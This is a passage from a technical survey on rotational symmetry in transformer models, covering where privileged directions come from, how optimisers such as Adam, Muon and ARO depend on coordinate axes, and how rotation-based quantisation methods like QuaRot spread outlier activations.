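Outlier dimensions are special because of where they lie in the coordinate system, and the 2023 experiments don't show what these dimensions mean. Several 2026 papers instead start with directions whose meaning is known from the output matrix. This matrix has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row u with the final activation vector x. Moving x along u raises that token's score, so the direction has a meaning in any basis.

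Each token's direction u in the output matrix rotates with the rest of the model. If a rotation R replaces the residual stream vector x with Rx and u with Ru, the dot product and angle between them stay the same. A token's direction might have most of its length on one coordinate before the rotation and be spread over hundreds afterwards, with no effect on the model's output. These dot products and angles therefore give no information about the coordinate axes.

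*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) uses the output matrix as a reference to study where a transformer does its intermediate work. The models had 12 layers, 768 coordinates and 125 million parameters. Oskin converted what each layer wrote to the stream into token scores, using the final normalisation and output matrix, and measured the angle between those scores and the model's final ones. An angle near 0 degrees means that the layer wrote something like the final prediction, and an angle near 90 degrees means that it contributed little to it.

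The outputs of attention layers were 75 to 96 degrees from the final scores throughout the model. The outputs of MLP layers stayed near 85 degrees for most of the model, then moved closer to the final scores, reaching about 55 degrees at the last layer.

As with the all-ones direction in the previous section, angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence of any purpose. Oskin ran a more informative test, rotating the value vectors in attention towards the output directions without compensating in the weights. A 10-degree rotation increased the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and a 20-degree rotation 84 times as much. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, because even a random rotation of that size seriously damaged the predictions.

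When each token kept its own rotated value, so that attention did not average across tokens, the ratios for the two smaller rotations fell to 1.05 and 1.14. The harm therefore came from mixing values across tokens. Oskin infers that models keep these values away from the output directions because averaging them would otherwise blur the predictions for different words. The intervention supports the claim about mixing, but this explanation is an inference from it.

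### Intermediate directions that vary between training runs

The output matrix doesn't seem to determine which directions a model uses for its intermediate work. Oskin compared two models trained from different random starting points, after aligning their output matrices as closely as possible. The directions that held the same intermediate content were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, close to the 91.4 degrees for random orientations. Within one model, the same measurement gave about 20 degrees.

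Oskin calls this a free gauge, meaning a choice that the model must make but that doesn't affect its function. It differs from the exact freedom derived at the start of the section, which rotates the output matrix along with everything else. If two models differed only by such a rotation, aligning their output matrices should also align their intermediate directions. The comparison instead shows that training can reach different internal arrangements that perform about equally well.

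*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes the differences between training runs as random rotations. It compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing their average would. When a fitted rotation was applied, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

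The rotations had the average size and the spread of angles expected of random rotations. But a random reordering of the axes with random sign changes would give nearly the same values for both, so we can't tell from these statistics whether the features in each copy lie along the axes. The result fits with Oskin's only if the best rotation for the intermediate layers differs from the one that lines up the output matrices, because a single rotation throughout the model would line up both.

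If the intermediate directions are arbitrary, a designer should be able to choose them. Oskin inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the model and trained the weights around it. A penalty during training kept the first half's work away from the prediction and the second half's close to it. Eight of the 13 rotations mixed all the coordinates, so the model had to adapt to them during training. The other five only reordered the coordinates and reversed some signs, which the surrounding weights can absorb almost completely. Across 25 runs with these rotations, the models correctly predicted the last word of a passage 26.3% of the time on average, compared with 26.6% for ordinary models. Accuracy varied more across these runs than across the ordinary ones, ranging from 22.6% to 28.7%.

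In another test, Oskin chose a random set of axes before training and added a penalty for correlations between the activations along them. Seven of eight runs produced a usable model. In these, the correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker along the chosen axes than along others, by a measure based on their squares. Perplexity rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5. The chosen axes form a privileged basis because training treats them differently from other directions, even though they are unrelated to the stored coordinates.

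All of these models were small and used the same architecture. Only five of the nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model, and Oskin's averages leave out the failures.

### Directions near the current prediction

Guda's reference is the output direction of the token that the model is about to predict, so it changes with the text. The method removes this direction from the activations for a set of prompts and sorts the remaining directions into three groups by how much the activations vary along them between prompts. The first group has the most variation, the second has the next most, and the third contains thousands of directions with little variation each.

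The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the first group had about four effective dimensions on short questions, regardless of the residual stream's width. More varied prompts gave higher counts, so the number depends partly on the prompts.

To find out what the groups do, Guda applied a random rotation within one group at every step while the ten instruction-tuned models continued a story. The rotation acted about 70% of the way through the model, with no compensation in the weights:

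| Directions rotated | Average position of the first changed token | Share of outputs whose framing changed |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.17 | 42.3% |
| Second group | 5.63 | 8.8% |
| 12 random directions | 22.86 | 1.5% |

A change of framing might mean asking the user a question instead of continuing the story. Rotating the first group changed the first token for 64% of prompts, even though the rotation did not change the predicted token's direction.

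The results show that directions with more variance affect the output sooner, but they are weaker evidence that this is because those directions are closer to the prediction. The groups differ in variance by construction, so rotating the first probably changes the activation vector most, and a larger change should alter the text earlier. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are not a clean control. Rotating the highest-variance part of the remainder also had about the same effect as rotating the second group, which suggests a gradual change rather than separate regions with different functions.

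### Anthropic's verbalizable workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, looks for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer, it estimates how a small change in the stream would affect the final activations at the same token and all later ones. Averaging these estimates over positions and a thousand prompts gives a matrix J. Each row of W_U J is a vector v for one token in the vocabulary. Adding a small amount of v to the stream makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

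These vectors also rotate with the stream. After a change of basis R, J becomes RJRᵀ and W_U becomes W_U Rᵀ, so their product becomes W_U J Rᵀ. Each token's vector v becomes Rv, as the activations do, so the method returns the same words as before.

The paper defines the "J-space" as the set of points reachable by adding positive multiples of a small number of these vectors. This is not a subspace in the usual sense. There are more tokens than coordinates, so with enough vectors one may be able to reach any point in the stream. For example, suppose we have three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Using one direction at a time, we can reach only the points on three rays, but using two at a time, we can reach the whole plane. The restriction to a few vectors makes the J-space special, though the exact number allowed is somewhat arbitrary.

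The evidence that these representations act as a workspace includes the effect of suppressing the J-space: the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The token vectors also interact more broadly with the model's weights than other vectors do. This pattern appears only in some layers. Early layers give no coherent words, and the last layers mostly represent the next output.

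### What "privileged" should mean

In the 2023 experiments, coordinate axes count as privileged because something in training appears to treat them differently. Oskin applies the word to the output directions, and the Anthropic paper to a set of representations with a particular role in reasoning. Guda argues that the field needs a definition and suggests that privileged geometry should at least be statistically distinct from the rest of the stream. Guda's own case for the term also relies on effects on the model's behaviour.

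Statistical distinctness alone is too weak a test for a privileged basis. In almost any trained network, activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the directions with the most variation statistically distinct. A direction's effect on behaviour is better evidence that it matters, but doesn't make it part of a privileged basis.

A subspace can be special without giving the stream a privileged basis, which needs a full set of axes. Suppose a model keeps everything relevant to its next word in one plane of a three-dimensional stream. We can tell that plane apart from the direction perpendicular to it, but any two perpendicular directions within the plane describe it equally well. RoPE's planes and LayerNorm's all-ones direction also single out subspaces without fixing a full set of axes. The output matrix picks out individual directions, but GPT-2 has 50,257 of them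 in a stream of 768 coordinates, too many to serve as axes.

Rotating the whole model, including its output matrix, separates the two kinds of privilege. The rotation spreads out the outliers and the kurtosis falls to 3, but every angle to an output direction stays the same, and the J-space still contains the same words. A model could therefore have meaningful output directions without outlier dimensions, or outlier dimensions unrelated to its output directions.

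## Rotating the parameters under different optimisers

Adam handles each weight separately, which made it the main remaining candidate for the cause of the outlier dimensions in the 2023 experiments. We can describe exactly how an optimiser depends on the axes by asking whether a training step commutes with a rotation, as we did for ReLU.

Let θ be the vector of all a network's parameters, and let L(θ) be the loss, the error that training reduces. For a rotation R, the function L̃(φ) = L(Rφ) is the same loss landscape in rotated coordinates, so L̃(Rᵀθ) = L(θ). Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, call an optimiser rotation-equivariant if its path rotates with the landscape. An optimiser that passes through θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on when minimising L must then pass through Rᵀθ₀, Rᵀθ₁, Rᵀθ₂ and so on when minimising L̃ from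 Rᵀθ₀.

Gradient descent meets this condition. It computes the gradient g of the loss at θ and moves to θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. By the chain rule, the gradient of L̃ at Rᵀθ is Rᵀg, so the second run moves to

Rᵀθ − ηRᵀg = Rᵀ(θ − ηg),

which is the first run's new point, turned. The same argument covers every later step. It also covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, provided that both runs use the same batches. Momentum replaces g with a weighted sum of past gradients, which all turn together.

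### Adam's first step

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and moves the parameter by ηm/√v. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) On the first step, after the usual correction for averages that start at zero, m is g and √v is |g|. Adam therefore moves by about η in every coordinate with a non-zero gradient, however large or small that gradient is. The steps in this table are in multiples of −η:

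| Gradient | Gradient descent's step | Adam's first step | Length of Adam's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The same, turned by 45 degrees: (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| The same, turned by 45 degrees: (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

For the gradient (1, 0), rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes Adam's step 41% longer but leaves its direction correct. For the gradient (3, 1), the same rotation makes the direction wrong. Adam's original step of (1, 1) should become (0, 1.41) in the rotated axes, but Adam still takes the step (1, 1).

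This first step applies the function g/(|g| + ε) to each coordinate, where ε is the tiny constant. The function is odd and pointwise, like tanh, so it commutes only with rotations that reorder the coordinates, with or without sign changes.

Sharing one scale across all the coordinates removes the problem. AdaSGD, a variant that Xie and colleagues use for comparison, divides the whole gradient by a single number based on the average squared gradient. For the gradient (1, 0), that average is 0.5, and dividing by its square root gives a first step of (1.41, 0). For the turned gradient, the first step is (1, 1), the same step turned by 45 degrees. On the first step, this is RMSNorm without gains, applied to the gradient instead of an activation vector.

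### The starting point matters too

The definition of an equivariant optimiser compares two runs whose starting points also differ by the rotation, so equivariance alone doesn't guarantee a model without special axes. The loss must also stay the same when we rotate the model, and the random starting weights must favour no direction.

For the residual stream, the first condition holds if the model trains without a separate normalisation gain for each coordinate.

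Gaussian starting weights with equal spread satisfy the other condition, since every rotated version of a starting point is equally likely. Gradient descent is then equally likely to reach any trained model or a rotated copy of it. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 don't have this symmetry. The possible values of two such weights fill a square, which extends 1.41 from the origin at its corners but only 1 along the axes. This unevenness can persist through training even though gradient descent treats all directions alike.

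### Replacing Adam in a small transformer

Training the same model with a different optimiser tests Adam's role directly. In a small 2024 experiment, a transformer with 12 million parameters was trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD and momentum. The excess kurtosis of its residual stream rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam, but stayed near 0, the Gaussian value, with SGD. Both runs reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

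The losses matched, so we can't attribute the difference to SGD producing a worse model. The result is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in this model, but it isn't conclusive for transformers in general. The model is less than a tenth the size of the one in the 2023 experiments, the text is unusually simple, and one comparison between optimisers can't show how much the architecture contributes.

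### What the architecture contributes

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, approached the problem from the other side, keeping AdamW and changing the architecture. Their measure of outliers starts with the root mean square sⱼ of each coordinate over many inputs, and then computes

Kurt = average of sⱼ⁴ / (average of sⱼ²)².

This measure is 1 if all d coordinates have the same magnitude and d if only one is nonzero, so its values aren't comparable with the Gaussian's value of 3.

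Changing the type of normalisation didn't prevent outliers. In a model with 130 million parameters, they appeared with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without gains, which had the highest kurtosis. Removing the normalisation layers from the blocks did reduce the outliers. To compensate for the missing layers, He and colleagues shrank what each layer adds to the residual stream and normalised the queries and keys, which stops a token's attention from collapsing onto a single other token. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the kurtosis of this "Outlier Protected" design stayed at or below about 20. The standard design's kurtosis peaked higher in every layer they plotted, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Both designs had a perplexity of 13.9, so the outliers weren't necessary for good predictions.

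RMSNorm without gains has no preferred axes, but an identity that He and colleagues use helps explain how it can still affect the outliers. Let X be a table of activations with n inputs as rows and d coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d · Kurt + (sum of squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = sum of squared entries of XXᵀ.

The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between the activation vectors of different inputs. Their squares have a larger sum when the vectors are more alike, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. The rotation affects only how the left-hand side divides between the two terms. Here are three cases with two inputs and two coordinates:

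| Activation vectors | Right-hand side | Off-diagonal part | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, turned by 45 degrees: (1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0) | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) | 8 | 0 | 1 |

When the two inputs have the same vector, a rotation can make all but one of its coordinates zero. When their vectors are perpendicular and equally long, as in the last row, the kurtosis is 1 in any basis. An architecture that makes the vectors for different inputs more alike therefore makes larger outliers possible, and an optimiser that depends on the axes may determine whether they appear on single coordinates. These separate roles for the architecture and optimiser are an inference, but they fit the finding that design choices which keep the vectors distinct during training also reduce outliers.

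He and colleagues also found that outliers depend on the optimiser's settings, and that large learning rates are important when the optimiser scales each coordinate separately. SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in axes fitted to the gradients, reduced the outliers. With both SOAP and the new block, rounding the weights and activations of a model with 125 million parameters to 8 bits raised its perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87. With Adam and the standard block, the same rounding raised perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4. The two setups differ in both optimiser and architecture, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

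### Running Adam on other axes

If Adam causes trouble by depending on the axes, we might expect it to train just as well with any other set of axes. Two groups tested this by rotating the parameters of whole networks. At each step, they computed the gradient, rotated it, used Adam to compute a step from the rotated gradient, and rotated that step back. A full rotation matrix for GPT-2 Small would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so both groups combined smaller rotations with reorderings of the parameters.

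These rotations can mix weights from different layers. Unlike rotations of the residual stream, they generally aren't symmetries of the loss, so they test whether Adam benefits from the ordinary axes, not whether it favours one of several equivalent models.

Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, on web text. Adam was fastest on the ordinary axes, but on rotated axes it was slower even than AdaSGD, which gives every parameter the same scale. Tripling the learning rate improved Adam on the ordinary axes, made it worse on the rotated ones, and caused AdaSGD to fail completely. AdaSGD's equivariance under rotation didn't make it the better optimiser.

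They explain Adam's advantage by the curvature of the loss. Their theory predicts that Adam converges faster when the absolute values of the entries in the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, have a small sum. A Hessian with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has a sum of 1. Rotating the parameters by 45 degrees can make all four entries 0.5, which raises the sum to 2, although the surface has the same shape. For GPT-2, the estimated sum at the end of training was about six times as large in the rotated run as in the ordinary one.

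In an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters and exactly controllable curvature, Adam's loss after 100 steps was 0.00002 on the original axes and 0.0025 after the largest rotation. AdaSGD's loss was 0.0041 regardless of rotation. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also learned faster with Adam on the original axes than on rotated ones, although rotated Adam beat SGD at three of the four batch sizes.

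Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, varied which weights the rotation could mix. Rotating all the parameters together slowed Adam's training by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but hardly affected a ResNet-50. Rotating each layer separately did less harm. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did not significantly harm any of the three networks, and slightly helped GPT-2. Most of Adam's benefit therefore seems to come from giving different neurons and layers different scales, and little from scaling each of a neuron's incoming weights separately.

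They also found axes that work better for Adam than the ordinary ones, which in turn work better than random ones. Every 200 steps, they computed the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient and used it to choose new axes for that layer. GPT-2 trained noticeably faster this way.

Maes and colleagues considered the explanation based on curvature promising but incomplete. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) again found that existing assumptions about the loss don't account for all the rotations. They suggested looking instead at how close Adam's update is to an orthogonal matrix.

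### When the data turns instead

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) show in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that rotating the inputs can have a similar effect. If every input x is rotated to Ux, a first layer with weights W needs weights WUᵀ to compute the same values. Rotating the data therefore amounts to rotating the first layer's parameters.

DePavia and colleagues give an example with two classes of points in a plane. One class forms two clusters on the right, one above the other, and the other class forms a single cluster on the left, so the best boundary bends between them. Earlier research had shown that a small ReLU network trained with a simplified Adam learns a bent boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent learns a straight line. When they rotated the points by π/32 (less than 6 degrees), Adam also learned a straight line, and a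 worse one than gradient descent's.

They prove that for any rotation other than the identity, some data of this kind produces such a change. The proof covers the simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, but they found similar behaviour in experiments with full Adam. In this example, Adam's preference for a bent boundary depended on how the data lay relative to the axes. The example is deliberately simple, so it doesn't show how often a small rotation would matter for real data.

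The remedy was again to choose the axes from the gradients. DePavia and colleagues sample gradients at many parameter settings, average the products ggᵀ, and run Adam along the eigenvectors of the averaged matrix. Rotating the data rotates these axes and the learned boundary with it.

### A test for any update rule

To see which optimisers treat equivalent models alike, we need rotations that leave the loss unchanged. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, by Devender Singh, studies them in the simplest setting, where a model uses two matrices U and V only through their product UVᵀ. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

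(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ,

so the pairs (U, V) and (UQ, VQ) give the same model. If G is the gradient for U at the first pair, it is GQ at the second. An update rule Φ that uses only the current gradient therefore treats the two pairs alike if Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q.

Singh proves, adapting an earlier theorem, that a rule satisfies this for every Q exactly when it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where H can be any function that turns GGᵀ into a matrix of the same size. One direction is quick to check. Since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, rotating the gradient leaves H unchanged, and the final G supplies the Q. For the other direction, the main point is that two gradients with the same GGᵀ can differ only by a rotation on the right, so an equivariant rule has no other information to use.

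Many optimisers take the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given step size, but they measure size differently. Gradient descent uses the square root of the sum of squared entries, and an idealised Adam uses the largest absolute entry. Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees leaves the first measure at 1 but reduces the second to 0.71. If rotating a matrix on the right doesn't change its size under an optimiser's measure, that optimiser is equivariant, provided that it breaks any ties in an equivariant way.

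Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, passes this test. It measures a matrix by its largest singular value, which rotation does not change. Given the singular value decomposition M = AΣBᵀ of the momentum matrix, Muon replaces the non-zero singular values in Σ with 1 and takes the step ABᵀ. Rotating M to MQ changes the step to ABᵀQ, as required. Muon therefore produces the kind of orthogonal update that Zhang and colleagues link to Adam's sensitivity.

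Shampoo is equivariant too. It multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients, and the matrix on the right rotates with those gradients. RMSProp, Lion and signum are not equivariant, for the same reason as Adam: they apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate. Adafactor saves memory by combining row and column averages of the squared gradients, but it isn't equivariant either, because the column averages depend on the axes.

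A transformer trained with Muon can still have axes that its optimiser favours, because Muon is usually applied to the hidden layers and Adam to the embeddings and the output matrix. Rotating the residual stream also rotates those two matrices, so Adam could favour the stream's coordinates.

### Nine optimisers on one problem

Singh next asked whether the symmetry affects which solution an optimiser finds. Each optimiser had to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from 462 random measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The hidden matrix had rank 3, meaning it was a sum of three patterns, each the product of one column and one row. With 1,600 unknown entries, infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, most of them with a much higher rank. All nine optimisers fitted the measurements almost perfectly, so the differences in this table come from which matrix each one found. Recovery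 error is the distance between the solution and the hidden matrix, divided by the hidden matrix's size. Effective rank measures how many patterns the solution uses.

| Optimiser | Equivariant? | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.00 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.42 | 10.6 |
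| Signum | No | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.57 | 14.4 |

Scalar-Adam shares one scale across all coordinates, like AdaSGD. The two groups didn't overlap in any of the three runs per optimiser. However, Singh chose each learning rate by its recovery error, which requires knowing the answer. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates, so this choice made little difference to it. The choice mattered a lot for Muon, which had an error of 0.91 at the learning rate where it fitted the measurements in the fewest steps.

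Adam's lack of equivariance also explains only part of its error. Gradient descent from a small starting point strengthens the largest patterns first, which favours a low rank. Adam gives weak coordinates large steps, which makes it depend on the axes and also weakens this ordering. To separate the two effects, Singh made a version of Adam that shares one scale within each row of U and V. This version is equivariant, but its scales still differ between rows. It reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.46, about 30% of the way to scalar-Adam's 0.20. The unequal row scales caused the rest of the gap.

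The pattern had exceptions on larger matrices, from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256. Although Signum depends on the axes, it recovered the hidden matrix almost exactly when it had more steps to reduce its learning rate. Shampoo, with one setting untuned, did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes. In a separate test at the original size, an equivariant optimiser that Singh designed also did worse than Adam, with an error of 0.61.

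Which solution is better depends on the data. When Singh added weaker patterns to the hidden matrix, gradient descent did better than Muon once those patterns made up more than about 4% of the matrix's total squared size. Singh also used the optimisers to fill in missing values in satellite and aerial images that record many wavelengths of light. With the best learning rate for each, gradient descent had 7.6% less error than Adam in one test, and Adam had 11% less than gradient descent in another. Reducing the learning rate brought scalar-Adam's solution close to gradient descent's, but Adam's stayed hundreds to thousands of times farther from it than two gradient descent runs with different learning rates were from each other.

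### Equivalent attention heads that drift apart

An attention head without RoPE has the same symmetry, since its scores don't change when we rotate its queries and keys together. To test whether this symmetry holds during training, Singh made pairs of transformers that computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key matrices, and trained both on the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh used other pairs that had no rotation but differed by a random change of about one part in ten million, to show how much rounding errors alone could make two models diverge.

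The models had two layers and learned to add numbers modulo 47, so that 40 + 10 gives 3. After one step with Adam, the outputs of a rotated pair differed about ten thousand times as much as those of a control pair. By the end of training, the products W_QᵀW_K, which determine the attention scores, differed by 56% on average. Rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change this product, so the two models had learned different attention patterns rather than the same patterns in different coordinates.

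With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error. Muon's rotated pairs separated later in training, but its control pairs separated by about the same amount. Muon amplified small numerical errors in this experiment, with or without a rotation.

The two Adam models were about equally accurate despite the difference. One pair of larger, 6-layer models trained on text had final errors of 1.579 and 1.585. The difference mattered more when Singh averaged the weights of two such text models. Even after the best rotation to align them, the average of an Adam pair had an error 0.052 higher than the two original models, while averaging pairs trained with the equivariant optimisers caused no measurable increase. Pairs that shared a short period of training before they separated could also be averaged without raising the error, so the problem arises mainly when training starts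 from scratch.

These experiments rotated only the starting weights and never measured outlier dimensions. They show that Adam's result depends on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's function, but not how that dependence produces the large values in the residual stream.

### Optimisers that choose their own axes

An optimiser can scale each coordinate separately and still be equivariant if its axes turn with the gradient. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues write several recent optimisers, without their running averages, in the form

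ΔW ∝ −R f(RᵀG).

The rotation Rᵀ expresses the gradient G in new axes, f computes a step in those axes, and R rotates the step back to the original axes. In SOAP, f is Adam. In SPlus, a related method, f keeps only the sign of each entry, and in an idealised Muon, f rescales every row to the same length. All three methods take R from the eigenvectors of GGᵀ.

Suppose we rotate the gradient to QG. Its eigenvectors rotate too, so R becomes QR, and the gradient in the new axes is unchanged, since (QR)ᵀQG = RᵀG. The function f therefore has the same input and output as before. Multiplying that output by QR instead of R gives the original step rotated by Q. (Eigenvectors can come in a different order or with opposite signs, but these functions commute with such changes.) The coordinate-wise function still has special axes, but they come from the gradient rather than from the coordinates in which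 the weights are stored. This may be why SOAP reduced the outliers in He and colleagues' experiments.

Gong and colleagues propose choosing R to suit the function f. Their optimiser, ARO, computes f(RᵀG) with the previous step's rotation, multiplies G by the transpose of the result, and takes the new axes from that product. In their tests on language models with up to 8 billion active parameters, AdamW needed 1.3 to 1.35 times as many training steps or tokens as ARO to reach the same loss, and Muon needed 1.1 to 1.15 times as many. ARO added less than 3% to the running time compared with Adam. These are the developers' own results, though they tuned AdamW carefully because the gains reported for earlier optimisers had shrunk under fairer comparisons.

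ARO also works on the embeddings and the output matrix, which most matrix optimisers leave to Adam. In one of the developers' experiments, the choice of rotation affected training efficiency more than the choice of f. They hypothesise that much of the benefit of recent matrix optimisers comes from the rotational symmetries of the residual stream and of the queries and keys. If so, layers that share a residual stream might also benefit from sharing a rotation, and the developers report improvements from doing this. Faster training alone can't confirm the hypothesis, since a good choice of axes could also help for reasons unrelated to symmetry.

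## Rotating a language model before rounding its numbers

Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and can make the model faster. Language models commonly use 16 bits for each weight and activation. A 4-bit version uses only small whole numbers, such as −7 to 7, and a step size that converts them back to ordinary values. *QuaRot*, the method that rotates a model's activations, sets the step s for each token's activation vector x by dividing its largest absolute value by 7:

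s = max |xⱼ| / 7, and Q(x)ⱼ = s · round(xⱼ/s).

With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, and 127 replaces 7. Since all the coordinates share one step, a single outlier makes the grid coarse for the others:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.8 | −1 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 8 bits | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1.42 | 60 |
| 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 bits, without the fourth value | 0.86 | −1.03 | 1.2 | |

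At 4 bits, the value of 60 makes the step 8.6, so the three small values all become zero. Giving each coordinate its own step would solve this but make multiplication harder. A layer adds up products over all the coordinates, and the hardware can multiply by the step once, after the sum, only if all the coordinates share it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, note that most hardware doesn't support separate steps for the coordinates of an activation vector.

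Rounding with a shared step commutes with reordering the coordinates, reversing their signs and scaling them all equally, but not with other rotations. It therefore gives the residual stream's axes a role they don't have in the exact function. In the 2023 experiments on outlier dimensions, rotating a trained model hardly changed its error, but they used a much finer rounding grid.

### Isolating or rescaling the outliers

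Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that ordinary 8-bit rounding fails as language models grow. They measured perplexity on web text:

| Parameters | 32 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits, with outlier coordinates in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

With ordinary rounding, the largest model did worse than the smallest. At 6.7 billion parameters, a single text produced about 150,000 outliers, all in six coordinates. The 2023 experiments showed many more outlier coordinates in a smaller model, but Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate only if it had outliers in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions.

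The outliers can't simply be removed, because setting those few coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Doing the same to an equal number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and multiplied the other 99.9% of the values in 8 bits. This preserved the models' accuracy, but it requires two kinds of arithmetic in each multiplication and could slow down the smaller models.

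SmoothQuant, a method from 2023, instead rescales each coordinate. Dividing the fourth coordinate by 10 reduces 60 to 6, and multiplying the weights that act on it by 10 leaves the output before rounding unchanged. The 4-bit step for the activations falls from 8.6 to 0.86, but a weight of 0.5 becomes 5, which can make the grid for the weights coarser. Xiang and Zhang (2024) point out in *DFRot* that scaling moves the outliers from the activations to the weights without removing them. SmoothQuant works well at 8 bits, where the grids are fine enough to split the outliers' range between activations and weights, but much less well at 4 bits.

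### Spreading an outlier with a Hadamard matrix

A rotation can spread an outlier over many coordinates, and the surrounding weights can absorb the rotation. *SliceGPT* (2024) had already relied on this absorption to make models smaller. It rotates the activations onto their principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and deletes the coordinates with the least variation. Its rotation concentrates the variation in a few coordinates, whereas QuaRot's spreads it out.

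QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, in which every entry has the same absolute value. The 2 × 2 version has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. To double the size, we arrange four copies in a square, reverse the signs in the bottom-right copy, and divide by √2 again. The 4 × 4 version turns (0, 0, 0, 60) into (30, −30, −30, 30).

With only four coordinates, values of 30 would still swamp values near 1. The residual stream of LLaMA-2 7B, an open language model from Meta, has 4,096 coordinates, so after rotation an outlier of 60 contributes 60/64, or 0.94, to each. Suppose the other 4,095 values are 1 or −1 at random. Without the rotation, 4-bit rounding turns them all into zero, an error of 1 each. With it, the largest value is about 4.6, so the rounding step is about 0.66 and the typical error about 0.19. Rotating back doesn't change the overall size of the error.

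A Hadamard matrix also takes little compute to apply, because its repeated structure lets us add and subtract pairs of numbers in stages. For 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 49,000 additions and subtractions, compared with nearly 17 million multiplications for a general matrix.

The rotation can create a larger outlier when several outliers line up with a row of the matrix. For example, the 4 × 4 matrix turns (60, 60, 60, 60) into (120, 0, 0, 0). If the sign of the last coordinate is reversed first, the matrix produces (60, 60, 60, −60) instead. QuaRot therefore reverses signs at random before applying the matrix. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) derives a worst-case bound that grows with the square of the number of outlier channels for a fixed matrix, but only linearly with random signs.

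### Rotations computed while the model runs

Folding a rotation into the weights adds no work when the model runs, but it isn't possible everywhere. Later weights can't undo a rotation made before an MLP's activation function, so QuaRot applies a Hadamard matrix after the activation function each time the model runs, and folds the inverse into the MLP's last weight matrix.

RoPE causes a similar problem for the keys, which the model stores so that later tokens can attend to them. A Hadamard matrix mixes the planes that RoPE rotates, so we can't fold it into the query and key weights. QuaRot rotates the queries and keys after RoPE. Both get the same rotation, so their dot products don't change. The model can then store the rotated keys in 4 bits per number. The values don't go through RoPE, so QuaRot can fold a rotation within each head into their weights, but mixing different heads takes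 another step at run time.

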